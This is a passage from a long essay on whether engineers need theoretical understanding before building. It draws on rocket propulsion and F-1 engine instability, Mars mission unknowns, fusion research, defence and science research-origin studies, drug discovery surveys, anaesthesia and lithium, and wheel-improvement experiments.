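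### Judging a flight before building anything

A rocket gains speed by throwing part of its own mass backwards. If it throws out 1% of its mass, its speed rises by about 1% of the speed of the exhaust. The rocket gets lighter as it burns, so each kilogram of propellant adds slightly more speed than the one before. Adding up all these small gains gives the equation behind the earlier figures for Brooks's larger planets:

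Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the total gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, ln is the natural logarithm, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn.

A spacecraft in low Earth orbit needs about 3.8 kilometres per second of extra speed to set off for Mars. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. By the rocket equation, the ship's weight before the burn must be e^(3.8/4.4), or about 2.4, times its weight after. A ship that weighs 100 tonnes after the burn must weigh about 240 tonnes before it, including 140 tonnes of propellant. This is feasible, since propellant routinely makes up about 90% of a large rocket's weight at launch. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ship would have to weigh about 4,500 tonnes before the burn, so engineers can reject that design without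 building it.

The same equation lets planners compare engines that don't exist yet. Entering and leaving a low orbit around Mars each take about 2.1 kilometres per second, which brings the total for a return trip to 8 kilometres per second. A ship burning hydrogen and oxygen must start with about 6.2 times its final mass. No engine that heats hydrogen in a nuclear reactor has ever flown, but one might have an exhaust speed of 9 kilometres per second, which would reduce the ratio to 2.4.

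But using the equation requires a figure for the exhaust speed. The British mathematician William Moore outlined much the same relation in about 1810, when nobody knew how fast the exhaust of the best possible fuel would be. So Brooks is right that people then could not have settled whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon.

By 1962 NASA knew roughly how much propellant a Moon landing would need, which helped it choose how to land. Descending from lunar orbit and climbing back requires a total change in speed of about 3.9 kilometres per second. With the propellants that Apollo's lander used, each tonne that made the round trip required a starting mass of about 3.6 tonnes in lunar orbit, including propellant. NASA decided to leave the main ship in orbit, with the fuel for the journey home, and send down only a small lander. The plan required two spacecraft to join together in space, which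 no one achieved until almost four years after the decision.

### An engine that shook itself apart

Theory helped much less inside the engines. Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, and each burned about three tonnes of propellant a second. The injector, a metal plate about a metre across, sprayed kerosene into the combustion chamber through 3,700 holes and liquid oxygen through another 2,600. Burning is never perfectly even, and a small surge in one place sends a pressure wave through the chamber. The wave grows if it makes the next drops of fuel burn faster while the pressure is already high. In the F-1, such waves usually spun around the chamber about 500 times a second. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine programme, recalls in NASA's *Solving Combustion Instability and Saving America's First Trips to the Moon* that the waves could burn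 through the chamber in milliseconds.

The F-1's engineers had hoped to enlarge the injector of a smaller engine, but the larger version was unstable. Oefelein and Yang (1993) report in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* that instability arose spontaneously in 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests, even though these ran at only two thirds of the final thrust. According to *Stages to Saturn*, NASA's history of the Saturn rockets, a presidential science adviser reportedly feared in 1961 that the engine might be too big to work. Instability destroyed a whole engine in June 1962, and by January 1963 the programme had lost two more. NASA's head of human spaceflight asked whether it was time to start work on a backup.

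Wernher von Braun, whose centre was responsible for the Saturn V, wrote in a November 1962 memo that researchers had studied combustion instability for ten years, but nobody understood it well enough to say how to design an injector that would avoid it. Industry had therefore fallen back on "almost a completely empirical approach". He complained that this was slow and expensive, and that it didn't add to understanding, because a cure for one engine usually didn't work on another. He was making the weak claim, and he soon succeeded without the understanding he wanted.

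From October 1962 to September 1966, a programme called Project First ran about 2,000 full-scale tests, out of roughly 3,200 tests in the engine's development. The engineers tried 14 basic patterns of holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are copper dividers that split the face of the injector into compartments. Instability was unpredictable, so a design could run smoothly by chance. The team therefore set off small bombs inside running engines and timed how long the pressure took to settle. In early tests the oscillations could last more than 1.6 seconds, but the successful design stopped them in less than a tenth of a second. The bombs saved hundreds of tests because the settling time gave every design a score, while waiting for instability would have given only a pass or a failure. Graded scores also helped Thompson evolve his circuit.

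Existing knowledge guided the search. Designers already trusted their calculations for the shape of the chamber and nozzle, so they could concentrate on the injector. More than 90% of the Project First tests used a single pattern of holes, or modified versions of it, with the same 13-compartment baffle. Theorists at Princeton and at a NASA laboratory also worked on the problem. Careful calculation preceded one of the most important changes, widening the fuel holes. Oefelein and Yang partly explain why this helped. Wider holes make larger drops, which burn farther from the injector, where the oxygen is more evenly spread and the waves get less support.

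The finished engine achieved about 94% of the theoretical value on a standard measure of how well the propellants burn. So theory could predict the engine's performance quite closely, but not whether the engine would survive. In 1967, the year the first Saturn V flew, William Brennan, a senior engineer at the engine's manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said that the causes of instability were "still not completely understood".

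All 65 F-1 engines on 13 flights worked without instability. This record alone is weak evidence that the engines were safe. If each had had a 1% chance of becoming unstable, there would still have been a 52% chance (0.99^65) that none of them did. The bomb tests are better evidence because they subjected the engine to disturbances about as large as its normal chamber pressure. Astronauts had good reasons to trust their lives to a machine that its makers could not fully explain, but it took years of destructive testing to establish them.

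### What nobody knows about sending people to Mars

NASA describes the range of options for a first crewed Mars mission as "relatively open". It has not settled how the crew would travel there, how they would land or what would carry them back into orbit.

Landing on Mars is hard because the atmosphere is thick enough to overheat a spacecraft but too thin to slow a heavy one in time. The heaviest rovers on Mars weigh about a tonne, whereas a crewed mission would need several landers, each delivering 20 tonnes or more. A lander with 20 times the mass but the same shape and density has only 20^(2/3) ≈ 7.4 times the area facing the air. Each square metre must slow 2.7 times as much mass, so the lander gets much closer to the ground before it has slowed enough. Engineers have proposed inflatable heat shields, and rockets that fire against the oncoming air at supersonic speed, but nobody has used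 either to land anything on Mars.

Nobody has launched anything from the surface of Mars into orbit. Doing so requires a change in speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second. With methane and oxygen, whose exhaust speed is about 3.6 kilometres per second, every tonne that reaches orbit needs about two tonnes of propellant at launch. The crew could bring the propellant from Earth or make it on Mars. An instrument on the Perseverance rover has made oxygen from Martian carbon dioxide, but it produced 122 grams in 16 runs, and a crewed launch would need tens of tonnes.

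The rocket equation does not predict how the journey would affect the crew. Instruments on the Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts of radiation a day on the way to Mars and about 0.65 a day on the surface. At those rates, a year of travel and 500 days on the planet would give each astronaut a dose of almost 1,000 millisieverts. NASA's career limit is 600. Estimates of the resulting cancer risk depend heavily on studies of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received mainly gamma rays, all at once. Astronauts would be exposed to heavy, fast-moving nuclei over several years, so the estimates must be extrapolated beyond the conditions they came from.

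Long weightlessness raises a similar problem. In one outline of a short visit to Mars, the crew spends 760 to 850 days in transit, but nobody has spent more than about 438 days in space on a single flight. Gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth, and nobody knows whether that is enough to protect bones and muscles. Only the Apollo astronauts have lived in partial gravity, and they stayed on the Moon for about three days at most.

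Life support already works well on the International Space Station, where machines recover about 98% of the water. But the station's crew receive spare parts from Earth and can go home within hours if something breaks, and a Mars crew could do neither. NASA's *Moon to Mars Architecture Update* (2025) adds that a radio message may take 22 minutes to arrive, so the crew could wait 44 minutes for an answer to an urgent question. This is one reason NASA decided that at least four astronauts, and perhaps six, should go to the surface, since a larger crew can include more specialists. NASA has also chosen nuclear fission as the main source of power there.

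NASA publishes lists of the technologies and data it still lacks for the Moon and Mars, and revises them every year. Benzon thought that people lacked the framework to make a comparable list for AGI. Such a list is valuable, but an item on it may take far longer to resolve than anyone expects. Combustion instability, for example, was already a familiar problem when work on the F-1 engine began.

### Dates that slipped

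As of August 2026, NASA had no official date for a crewed Mars landing. Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026) says that in 1969 the agency considered going as early as the 1980s, although the most ambitious version of the plan required its budget to more than double by 1980. In 2003 the European Space Agency outlined a series of missions ending with people on Mars in about 2030 or 2033. Governments didn't fund the early steps in the American plan, and Europe didn't complete its own early steps on schedule. Space Daily concludes that the obstacle is bureaucratic and not technical, but it is both, because NASA hasn't decided how to land or take off.

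Private funding has not prevented such delays. In 2017 Elon Musk hoped that his company SpaceX would send people to Mars in 2024. Its Starship rocket has now reached orbit, but Jones (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

Landing people on the Moon is known to be possible, but even repeating Apollo has been slow. Around the 50th anniversary of the first landing, NASA expected to return astronauts to the Moon by 2024. NASA (2026) now plans to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency will wait for test results before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. A landing in 2028 would come 56 years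 after the last one.

### Fusion: the right equations and a missing number

Fusion power has taken longer still. Light atomic nuclei release energy when they join, as they do in the Sun. Physicists at Cambridge fused deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 1934, and the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Three years later the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades.

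In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a fusion reactor would have to meet. The fuel must be hot and dense enough, and keep its heat for long enough, for fusion to replace the heat as fast as it escapes. The usual fuel is an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At these temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

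Suppose that each cubic metre contains n nuclei at temperature T, measured in units of energy. The plasma then holds 3nT of heat, and if it loses this heat over a time τ, it needs 3nT/τ of heating to stay hot. Fusion supplies n²RE/4, where R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy from each reaction that stays in the plasma. Ignoring losses by radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot if

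nτ > 12T/(RE)

At about 170 million degrees, nτ, the density of nuclei multiplied by the time the plasma holds its heat, has to be about 2 × 10^20 seconds per cubic metre. A plasma with 10^20 nuclei per cubic metre, roughly 250,000 times thinner than air, must therefore hold its heat for about two seconds. A pellet crushed by lasers is so dense that less than a billionth of a second is enough.

Lawson's calculation shows what τ has to be, but not how to achieve it. Magnets can hold a hot plasma away from the walls, but turbulence carries the heat out, and early machines lost it far faster than their builders had hoped. In 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion by heating its fuel, and had to withdraw the claim within months. A decade later Soviet physicists got much better results with a ring-shaped design called the tokamak. In 1982 a German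 team found that the plasma in their tokamak sometimes switched by itself into a state that held its heat about twice as long. Many later designs rely on this state, which nobody had predicted.

ITER is an international tokamak under construction in France. Its designers could not calculate the energy confinement time, τ, from physical laws alone, so they fitted a formula to measurements from many smaller machines and extrapolated it to ITER's size. The formula gives 3.7 seconds. The designers knew from theory what conditions the plasma had to meet, but they relied on an empirical formula to predict whether it would meet them.

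Physicists have made progress toward fusion power. In 1997 JET, a European tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while receiving 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in 2025 it reached 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot.

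At the end of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. ITER's current schedule, set in 2024, has research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. It should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives, but it will not generate electricity. Private companies have promised faster results. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s. Neither had shown a net energy gain when it made its plans.

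A plant would also have to make its own fuel. Producing one gigawatt of fusion power for a year uses about 56 kilograms of tritium, more than the world's civilian stock. Engineers intend to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape, so the design needs materials that multiply them. The physics of this is well known, but nobody has run such a system at full scale. The neutrons will also damage the walls, and nobody knows how often a plant would have to stop and replace them, or whether its electricity would be cheap enough to sell.

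### Why some theories save more work than others

Nuclear fission went much faster. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a working reactor four years later. A Soviet plant began to supply electricity to a grid in 1954. Fermi's team had first built about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite and measured how neutrons multiplied in them, so they could predict quite accurately how large a pile had to be to sustain a chain reaction.

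Urgency and wartime money explain part of the difference, but fission was also easier to calculate. Neutrons in a reactor hardly ever collide with one another, so they behave in a large pile much as they do in a small one. In a rocket engine or a fusion plasma, every part of the fluid pushes on its neighbours, and a small change in one place can grow until it affects everything. Physicists had the basic equations long before they could use them, as with the flow of air over a wing, and nobody in the 1960s could solve them for the F-1 engine.

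"The principles are known" can mean that people have the right equations, or that they can use them to work out whether a particular design will succeed. Spacecraft designers can predict a rocket's path this way, but not yet the health of its crew. When people can't predict whether a design will work, they have to test it, as BASF's chemists did with thousands of catalysts for ammonia.

Benzon's contrast still holds, but it is smaller than it first appears. A project based on known principles is much less likely to be chasing something impossible, as the alchemists were when they tried to make gold. Engineers who know the principles also have a better idea of where to search, which saved years on the F-1. But known principles don't prevent turbulence or stop a parliament from cutting a project's funding. The moderate claim compares building without a theory to building with one, and fusion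 shows that people can have a good theory, work for more than seventy years and still not have a power station.

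## Surveys of where inventions and medicines came from

The steam engine, Apollo and fusion are single cases, and people on either side can choose the ones that support their view. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by tracing the origin of every invention or medicine in a set. Their results differ enormously, mostly because they counted different things.

### Twenty weapons and five innovations

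The US Defense Department spent about 10 billion dollars on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963. Some critics thought civilian agencies could do enough of this research to let the defence budget shrink. The department set up Project Hindsight partly to test that idea. Its final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 20 military systems, including nuclear missiles, naval mines, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite.

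Teams of scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. They compared it with the equipment it replaced, looked for science or technology that the older equipment had not used, and traced each piece back to the people who thought of it. They counted "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They found 710 and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

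Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the US Department of Defense's study, reported in 1967 that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the research events they examined. The department had directly financed more than 85% of the new knowledge, although it had provided only about 60% of the money that Americans spent on such research. Undirected science, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, supplied 0.3% of the events, or about two.

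Many scientists objected. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 news article in Physics Today, reports that federal officials denied that the result had any direct relevance to basic research in general, but were considering a similar study of basic research. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago soon carried out a study for the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, and published it as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

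TRACES covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memories, and matrix isolation, which lets chemists study short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. It attributes about 70% of the key events to research with no practical mission. Each agency had therefore paid for a study that favoured the kind of research it funded.

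The two teams could have reached these results honestly, because they followed different rules. Hindsight left out everything before 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. A hypothetical radar set from 1960 might have depended on seven pieces of undirected research from before the war and three pieces of military research from the 1950s. Undirected research would then account for 70% of the events under TRACES's rules and none under Hindsight's.

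Hindsight also counted only what was new since the previous model. The designs of the old missile and its replacement both relied on Newton's laws, so the laws were not counted. Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted no more than a small improvement to a fuse. TRACES, by contrast, included two techniques used mainly in scientific research, which were always likely to have scientific origins.

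Project Hindsight's final report warns against drawing conclusions about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole. It argues that people who knew nothing of the quantum theory of solids would hardly have invented the transistor. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science reached engineers mainly through general theories, handbooks and university courses, channels that a count of recent events would miss.

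Neither study measured whether builders understood what they were building. Military researchers can work out a mechanism, and scientists with no practical aim can discover by chance an effect they can't explain. The timing of Hindsight's events is more relevant. Work on the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 cargo aircraft began after managers were wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of Lance's events happened after development had started, as did 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. Engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience and had to do more research. They still finished the weapons, so they did not need all the knowledge before they began.

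### Patents that cite scientific papers

Computers later made it possible to survey millions of inventions. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, economists at Northwestern University, used citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. Of the patents, 61% connect to an article, either directly or through other patents. Of the articles with at least one citation, 80% connect to a later patent. The links were typically two to four steps long.

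This sample is far less selective than Hindsight's or TRACES's, although it omits inventions that nobody patented. But a connection several steps long may mean very little, because indirect links arise easily. Suppose only one patent in ten cites an article, and every patent cites ten earlier patents chosen at random. Then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of patents cite at least one patent that cites an article. Real patents mostly cite others in their own field, so the links cluster and the true figures will differ.

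Even a direct citation is weak evidence that the inventor understood how the invention worked. Patents cite earlier work mainly to establish what is new and therefore what the owner can claim. Patent examiners add some of the citations, so the inventor may never have read the cited article. The article may also report results without explaining them. For example, a patent on an ammonia catalyst could cite a paper that only lists how well similar metals performed, which is an empirical regularity at best. Citations also miss a lot of influence, because an engineer who uses Newton's laws has no reason to cite Newton.

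Ahmadpoor and Jones give good evidence that most patented technology has some connection to published research, but their method can't show whether an inventor worked from a theory or copied a recipe out of a journal.

### How new medicines were found

Medicines allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers look for them in two ways that require different amounts of knowledge. In phenotypic screening, they test compounds on cells, microbes or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, whether or not anyone can explain it. In target-based discovery, they first choose a molecule, usually a protein, that they believe plays a part in the disease, then look for a compound that acts on it.

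Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1999 to 2008. They identified 75 as first-in-class, meaning they worked in a new way. Of these, 25 were biologics, which are mostly large molecules such as antibodies. Of the 50 small-molecule drugs, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from known targets. The other five were natural substances or their close relatives. One of the 28, the antibiotic linezolid, came from a search for compounds that stop certain bacteria from growing. Researchers learned only later that it blocks an early step in making proteins. Swinney and Anthony still listed the mechanism as unknown for nine of the 28.

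This result was surprising because the industry had concentrated on targets for years. Swinney and Anthony explain it by the number of assumptions each method requires. Either method fails if a promising laboratory result doesn't carry over to patients. The target-based method also fails if the target doesn't matter in the disease, or if the compound acts on it in the wrong way. If each of these three assumptions had an even chance of being right, only one target-based project in eight would succeed. In *How Medicines Were Discovered*, a talk he gave after retiring, Swinney says that researchers find first-in-class medicines "without a blueprint".

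By contrast, among 164 follower drugs (later drugs of the same kind), 83 came from known targets and only 30 from phenotypic screening. Once researchers knew how the first drug acted, they could look for better compounds that acted the same way. These figures fit the weak claim quite well, since knowing the mechanism seems to have helped more with improving a type of medicine than with finding it.

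In 2014 Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis published a count that seemed to reverse the main result. Their count covered five more years, and they found that 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs came from known targets. They classified only eight as products of phenotypic screening. The table sorts both sets of drugs the same way.

| First-in-class drugs | Swinney and Anthony, 1999–2008 | Eder and colleagues, 1999–2013 |
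|---|---|---|
| Small molecules found through a known target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without one | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics | 25 | 34 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the drugs. Eder's team counted 33 of the 34 biologics as target-based, because researchers usually design an antibody to attack a particular protein. Swinney and Anthony agree that their 25 biologics could count as target-based too, which would raise their target-based total from 17 to 42 out of 75.

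Eder's team also defined phenotypic screening more narrowly, as the testing of large numbers of compounds. They put another 25 drugs in a separate category because researchers had started from a substance with known effects. One of these, a treatment for damaged skin, comes from a family of plants that people have used against warts since about 400 BC. The team reports that researchers identified all 25 without relying on a hypothesis about a target, so they belong with the eight when the question is whether understanding has to come first, though the distinction is useful to a company deciding how to organise its laboratories. Even the cholesterol drug ezetimibe, which came out of a target-based project, belongs with them, because researchers noticed that the compound had effects in living animals that did not depend on the target.

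The extra five years made a difference because most of the first-in-class drugs approved from 2009 to 2013 began with a target. Eder's team found that a first-in-class drug typically took 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval, and most of the tools for working with targets only became available between 1985 and 2000. Work on many of the drugs approved before 2009 therefore began when researchers had little choice but to test compounds for their effects.

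Knowing the target is also far short of knowing how to make a drug. For 21 of the 45 target-based small molecules, researchers began by screening many compounds against the target. For another 18, they began with compounds already known to act on the target or on something similar. They designed the starting point from knowledge of the target in only six cases. Like BASF's chemists with their ammonia catalysts, drug researchers usually knew enough to choose a good test but still had to search.

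More recent work has not settled the question. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents to trace the origin of every approved drug, and found that only 9.4% of small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. The figure is low partly because it counts only discoveries made in tests on a target, while the total includes follower drugs and drugs discovered before such tests existed. Sadri (2021), in *Discovery Origins of All Approved Drugs*, an earlier list of the evidence for each drug, gives priority to the discoverers' own accounts. Discoverers know best what happened, but they may make a lucky find sound more planned than it was.

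Even when a drug is labelled "target-based", researchers may have understood less about how it works than the label implies. *measuring drug target success*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that drugs often work differently from how their developers supposed. It adds that a developer who proposes no mechanism will lose credibility, so researchers have a reason to name one before they are sure.

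A more serious problem with all these counts is that they include only drugs that succeeded. If companies ran 900 target-based projects and 100 phenotypic ones, even Eder's figures for small molecules would mean success rates of 5% for target-based projects and 32% for phenotypic ones. If the numbers of projects were reversed, the rates would be 45% and 3.6%. Nobody has a complete record of how many projects of each kind companies started, or what they spent on them. Over six decades, the cost of bringing a new drug to market doubled about every nine years after inflation, despite advances in biology. But regulators also came to demand more evidence, and new drugs had to compete with effective older ones.

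Records of clinical trials include failures as well as successes. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues compared drug programmes whose targets had support from human genetics with programmes whose targets did not. A target has genetic support if, for example, people born with a variant of the relevant gene are more likely to get the disease. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market. This is some of the best evidence for the moderate claim because it compares success rates. But a genetic link only suggests that a protein matters in a disease, and may not explain how.

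### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often prescribe drugs long before anyone can explain how they work. Scientists discovered the early antibiotics by testing whether bacteria grew when exposed to them. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that scientists often learned how these drugs worked many years after their approval. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane explained that it stops the body from making substances involved in pain and inflammation.

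General anaesthetics have taken even longer to explain. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in a Boston hospital in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil are stronger. For example, the gas halothane dissolves in oil about 160 times as well as nitrous oxide, and patients need about 1/140 as much of it. For decades many scientists therefore thought that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But some compounds that dissolve well in oil do not anaesthetise animals, and researchers now think that proteins are the main targets. Mice with one small change in a particular protein are much harder to anaesthetise with the common drug propofol. Nobody has fully explained how acting on these proteins makes a person unconscious.

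Without this explanation, anaesthetists rely on measurement. They know the concentration of each gas that stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon makes a cut, and they monitor the patient's breathing, heartbeat and oxygen throughout the operation. In 2012, Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues pooled studies covering more than 21 million operations. They found that deaths caused solely by anaesthesia had fallen from about 357 per million before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Better monitoring and training probably explain most of the improvement. Anaesthesia became about ten times safer while its central mechanism remained unclear, which is a problem for the weak claim.

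Lithium treatment for bipolar disorder came from a mistaken theory. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, and injected guinea pigs with patients' urine. He used a lithium salt in some of these experiments because it dissolved easily, and noticed that it calmed the animals. He then gave lithium to ten manic patients and reported in 1949 that they had improved, some of them dramatically. Scientists have since found several enzymes that lithium blocks, but they don't agree on which of these effects stabilises mood.

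Cade's report could not rule out that his patients would have recovered without lithium, since episodes of mania usually end by themselves. A randomised trial can test whether a drug made the difference. In 1970 Poul Christian Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues published one with 84 patients who were already taking lithium. They randomly assigned patients to stay on lithium or switch to a placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew which they were getting. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on the placebo had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 on lithium.

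Random assignment works even if nobody knows what causes relapses. Whatever the causes are, they should be about equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. If lithium had no effect and the same 21 people were going to relapse anyway, random assignment would put all of them in the dummy-pill group about twice in a billion times. The trial was therefore excellent evidence that lithium prevents relapses, though it didn't show how.

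Trials can also show that a treatment based on a plausible but incomplete understanding of how a disease works is harmful. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. In a large American trial, two of the drugs did suppress them, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

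But a trial supports only what it tested. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be one in 1,000, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of seeing no cases. A trial may also be a poor guide to patients who differ from those who took part, and knowing the mechanism can then save lives. The kidneys treat lithium much like sodium, so a person who eats very little salt retains more lithium. In the late 1940s, Americans with heart disease who had to avoid ordinary salt seasoned their food with lithium chloride instead. Several died of lithium poisoning before the authorities took lithium chloride off the market in 1949, the year Cade published his results. Doctors who know how the kidneys treat lithium can foresee this danger without a trial, and they now warn patients not to cut down suddenly on salt.

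## Experiments with people who improve tools they do not understand

To study how much understanding people need to improve a tool, psychologists give them an unfamiliar device, let them improve it, and test what they know about it. Nobody can rerun the history of medicine to see what doctors would have achieved with more or less understanding, but these experiments do something similar on a small scale.

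Much of this research is about how people without science came to make tools as good as bows and kayaks. Some researchers, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, credit our ability to reason about causes. Others, including the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, think people mostly copied whatever worked best, so small improvements accumulated over generations without anyone fully understanding why they worked.

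### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a 100-gram weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12^4 = 20,736 settings. Students in Lille, France, tried to make the wheel roll as fast as possible. They chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then adjusted the real wheel and released it.

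The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia is how hard the wheel is to set turning, and it grows with the square of each weight's distance from the axle. A weight in the outermost position is almost six times as far out as one in the innermost, so it adds about 33 times as much inertia. If the top and right-hand weights are farther out than the others, the centre of mass is off the axle and gravity helps the wheel to start. The fastest setting is a compromise, because moving those weights outwards also makes the wheel harder to turn.

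The students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each, so each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible settings. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. This cut the time the wheel took to roll a metre from about 29 seconds to about 25, when the best possible time was about 23.

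After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Someone who guessed every time would get 3.3 right on average. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 and the fifth averaged 4.5, so measured understanding had not improved even though the wheels had.

However, the students had something to guide their search. They did a little better than guessing on the test, and when they made the wheel lopsided, they usually did so in the direction that helps it start. They also got a quick and accurate score for every attempt, which made searching easier. And the experiment didn't compare them with people who knew the physics. An engineer could use mechanics to rank all the settings on a computer before rolling the wheel once. The result is good evidence that people can improve a device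 without understanding it better, but it doesn't contradict the weak claim that improvement is harder without understanding.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, and students' understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, 15 were about inertia, 17 were about the centre of mass, six covered both, and 18 were irrelevant.

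The partial theories narrowed the range of wheels that students tried. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about inertia, but worse on those about the centre of mass. Theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. Students who inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same uneven understanding, probably because people learn little about settings they never try. In this task the gains and losses cancelled out. The researchers expect partial theories to do more harm when a device depends on many factors, but they did not test this.

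### Did the students learn more than the test showed?

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon believed that tools improve largely because people can reason about how physical objects work, an ability they call technical reasoning. Responding to the Lille experiment in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they write that "no difference" was always a wrong answer in the test. A student who expected the three answers to come up equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, even when she had a good idea which wheel was faster.

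This flaw can't fully explain the result. If every student wasted a third of her answers in this way, the test would still show two thirds of any gain in understanding. Ten questions are also too few to detect small gains. The Lille data are compatible with an improvement of up to about a quarter of a point per student, or one point over the whole chain.

Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle and wrote two new tests of 24 questions, without the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who never worked with the wheel. This time understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

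The Lyon result contradicts the Lille result about whether understanding improved, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. The faster wheels may instead have improved understanding, since a student who inherits a fast wheel can learn from it that the weights belong near the axle. In a 2024 review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex and his colleague Alex Mesoudi still held that people only need to copy successful solutions selectively.

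A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They report in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) that the wheels again got faster. Scores on the Lille test, which no longer offered "no difference" as an answer, rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. But the theories that people wrote improved over the first four generations, by about 0.4 points per generation on a scale from 0 to 4, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The fifth generation wrote worse theories, perhaps because they knew nobody would read them. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

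The chains seem to have accumulated empirical regularities, which are more than a recipe but don't explain the mechanism. In Lille, a theory counted as being about inertia if it included the idea that the wheel goes faster when its weights are close to the axle. The Gothenburg team likewise gave points for correct information about inertia and the centre of mass. But a person can notice that wheels with weights near the axle go faster without knowing why, and in Gothenburg everyone after the first person in a chain could also repeat the theory they had inherited.

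The psychologist Cecilia Heyes made a related complaint about a later article by Osiurak and two colleagues. Her paper *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* argues that researchers must say what they mean by causal understanding before anyone can work out whether better tools depend on it. Osiurak's group sometimes describes technical reasoning as ordinary reasoning applied to physical things, and sometimes as a special way of thinking. She adds that people in modern Western countries may not reason about tools as other people do, or as our Stone Age ancestors did.

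### Attractive mistakes and changing conditions

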